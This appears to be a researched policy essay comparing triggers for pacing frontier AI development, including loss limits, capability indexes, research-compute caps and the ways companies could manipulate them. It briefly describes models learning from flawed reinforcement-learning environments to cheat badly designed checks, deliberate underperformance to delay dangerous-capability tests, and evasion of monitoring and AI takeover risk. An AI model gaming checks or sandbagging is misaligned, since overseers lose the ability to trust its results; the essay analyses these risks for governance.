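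The measurement may exaggerate the change. The chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That switch came with GPT-4o's release in 2024, too early to explain a break in 2026. OpenAI acknowledges it had only a small amount of held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the chart's shape is an artifact, and notes that newer models train more on code, the kind of text in the test. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the shape.

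Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on Ord's point about code. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the three measures were strongly correlated. The use of code may therefore matter little, though OpenAI's models could differ from open ones.

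Benchmark scores didn't start rising faster at the same time. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a matching break in early 2026. In a December 5 note, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Using them better can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation.

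Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. A gate that required tests after every fixed drop in loss would have made OpenAI test several times as often in 2026 as before. A gate based on either index would have left the testing schedule roughly unchanged.

### Kaplan's reply

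In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in return. Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

He illustrates this with OpenAI's models, scored on an index that Anthropic uses internally. The table combines figures from The Rupture Brief, 凤凰网 and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

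| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A falling loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on an internal index. Outsiders can't check that index, but the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o1 on public science and math tests supports the same conclusion.

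Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the loss of its base model, the version that has had only pretraining. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. The 95 percent interval for that share is 35 to 75 percent.

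If the same holds at the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Two years under the limit would still bring about 14 points, slightly more than the best open models gained in one year without it. Ivanov isn't sure the result transfers to those companies. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably put more effort into the later stages, so the limit could slow progress by less than this.

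Kaplan lists that change of effort as another drawback. He thinks limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment rewards a model for passing a badly designed check, for example, the model can learn to cheat the check instead of doing the task.

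Companies could still manipulate the figure. Kaplan would therefore track loss alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work with Amodei's proposed waiting periods.

The last two would be hard to turn into limits because monitorability has no numerical thresholds and METR reported uncertainty about research speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a start. It reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to have third-party evaluators working inside the company monitor these figures.

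### Tokenizers and manipulation

Companies can't compare their published losses directly, because they measured them on different text and use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the average error per token and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed loss limit.

Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters of code with a total error of 175 each. The first model's tokenizer splits the code into 250 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.70. The second splits it into 350 tokens, which gives 0.50. If the gate applied to models with a log-perplexity below 0.60, it would apply only to the second. Dividing the total error by the number of characters gives 0.175 for both.

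A straightforward solution would be for a third party to measure every company's models on the same text and report the error per character. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble the dataset. The third party would have to keep the text secret or replace it regularly so that companies couldn't train on it.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent, because a company under a loss limit benefits from a worse score. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because assigning zero probability to a token that occurs makes the error infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

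An auditor would notice that trick, but a smaller distortion could be enough. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.68, and a certain token makes up 1 percent of the test text. The company trains the model to lower the probability it gives this token from 0.5 to 0.0001. The average loss rises by 0.085, to about 0.77. A model inside Pachocki's range would then appear slightly weaker than the models that began solving open math problems.

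Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model to bring out any ability the company had hidden. But it may not always be clear what counts as manipulation. A company might have good reasons to adopt an unusual tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either could change the score.

凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks a company could evade the limit at almost no cost. Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a pretrained model is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though a company could easily and deliberately raise it on a known dataset. Keeping the test text secret would therefore help, but a loss limit with serious consequences would still need auditors with access to the training process.

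### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues analyzed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They support it but prefer other ways of slowing AI down. Besides manipulation, they mainly worry that researchers would keep finding better algorithms that their companies couldn't yet use in a large run.

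For example, suppose a limit of 0.780 holds for a year, and pretraining becomes ten times as efficient in that time. On Microsoft's curve, a company that needed 10^26 FLOP to reach the limit at the start of the year could use the same amount to reach 0.752 at the end. That would be a tenfold jump in effective compute in one run, without training any larger model in between. The jump would be larger if the company had also bought more chips during the year.

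Another company could also steal the unused methods, or one participant could break the agreement and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. Another precaution would be to lower the loss limit in small steps, with a full round of tests at each. In this example, two steps of √10 (about 3.2x) in effective compute would mean stopping at a loss of about 0.764 and again at 0.752.

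They also think current pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Such a system could probably build more capable ones without breaking the loss limit. They still think the limit is worthwhile, because it would delay some progress and establish a standard that companies could improve. They want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify.

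The other weak point is the milestone that would let development resume. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find out soon. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" could mean almost any new tool. Developers would need to specify a test for that successor before they reach the limit, for example by setting what share of planted misbehavior it must catch and how many false alarms it may raise.

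### Capability indexes

A capability index can include the effects of reinforcement learning because it measures the finished model. A gate based on such an index could require a full round of dangerous-capability tests whenever a company's best score rises by a set number of points.

The interval between tests could be based on the recent trend in scores. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best score on its index rises by 16.6 points a year. If training compute grows 5x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and the best score would rise by about 24 points in that time. Testing at every 4-point rise would mean testing about every three months, the interval that Anthropic and Google DeepMind first promised.

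An index can also show when one company changes pace. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. It suggests that Anthropic's change came later because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, a loss limit would probably have missed both changes.

But points on an index don't have a fixed meaning. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The statistical model behind the index determines how far apart the scores are, so a four-point step might be a small change in ability at one level and a large one at another.

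High scores may also exaggerate what a model can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI, and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. A company that relied on the index alone could greatly overestimate how close its models were to automating research.

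A general capability index can also miss a dangerous improvement, which is worse than a false alarm. In a simple average of 20 benchmarks, a 40-point improvement on a biology test raises the average by only two points. So although a general index is a good way to decide when to run dangerous-capability tests, it can't replace them. Companies can also train models to do well on the benchmarks, but if high scores trigger the tests, this would only make them happen sooner. To delay them, a company would have to make its model underperform or test it with poor tools.

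### Capping compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that each company can spend on "capabilities" work, which includes training stronger models, generating data for them and running experiments to improve algorithms. In the paper's example, this work takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a cap and 20 percent with one. Most of the difference goes to serving customers, which rises from 19 to 51 percent of the total.

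The scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs its computing jobs, recording details such as the chip-hours used, who ran the job, and which code or model it involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities work.
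4. An outside auditor verifies the totals.

Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to adopt a more durable policy.

A cap on research compute restrains algorithmic progress as well as large training runs, so it addresses the main weakness that Larsen and colleagues found in a loss limit. It also covers reinforcement learning. But unused computing capacity can build up while the cap is in force, and a company could move chips back to research as soon as it ended.

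The hardest part is deciding which work counts as capabilities work. Research on how to supervise a model, for instance, might also make the model more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count too much rather than too little. They would tolerate misclassified work that uses hardly any compute, because it barely affects the total. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies mislabeling capabilities work or running it on outside computers. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat.

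Auditors could use the same records to enforce other rules. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on research inputs, including a waiting period before internal use, needs these records because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge research caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

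*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to look for safety compute outside capability research. It models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. These figures come from simulations with assumed values, so they are weak evidence about actual risk. But they suggest that the benefit of a research cap depends partly on where the freed compute goes, and in Dean and Larsen's example most of it goes to customers.

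A research cap slows a company whether or not its models are dangerous, and it doesn't determine when to test them. A gate could instead use the company's logs, requiring a full round of tests each time the company logs another set number of chip-hours on capabilities work. This total would include failed experiments and exploratory research, which the EU's compute rules exempt. Like a raw compute threshold, the chip-hour threshold would need regular adjustment as methods improve.

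### Comparing the triggers

No trigger does well on every criterion. The ratings below assume that a company reports its figures honestly, except in the column on manipulation.

| Trigger | Known before training | Comparable across companies | Hard to manipulate | Covers post-training | Tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, with common counting rules | Mostly | Counts the compute but can understate the gain | Weakly, and less as algorithms improve |
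| Effective compute | Roughly | Poorly, because baselines differ | Partly | Only if the measure includes it | Better than raw compute |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, from smaller runs | Only on shared text, per character | Only with auditors | No | Partly |
| Capability index | Roughly | Yes, with the same tests and effort | Partly | Yes | Fairly well, but can hide a gain in one area |
| Research compute | Yes, from the budget | Only with a common definition | Only with auditors | Yes | Weakly, because it measures effort |
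| Dangerous-capability tests | Poorly | Partly | A pass is easier to fake than a failure | Yes | Most directly, for known dangers |

In the last row, a "pass" means that the model failed to do anything dangerous, which a company can arrange by testing it badly.

The triggers work at different times, so a developer can use several. Before a large run, it can forecast the loss and book testers for when the model is expected to reach the next limit. After each major stage of post-training, it can run the index and bring the tests forward if the score has jumped. A rule requiring tests when either measure crossed its limit could have covered GPT-4.5 for its low loss and o3 for its high score. To avoid such a rule, a company would have to manipulate both measures.
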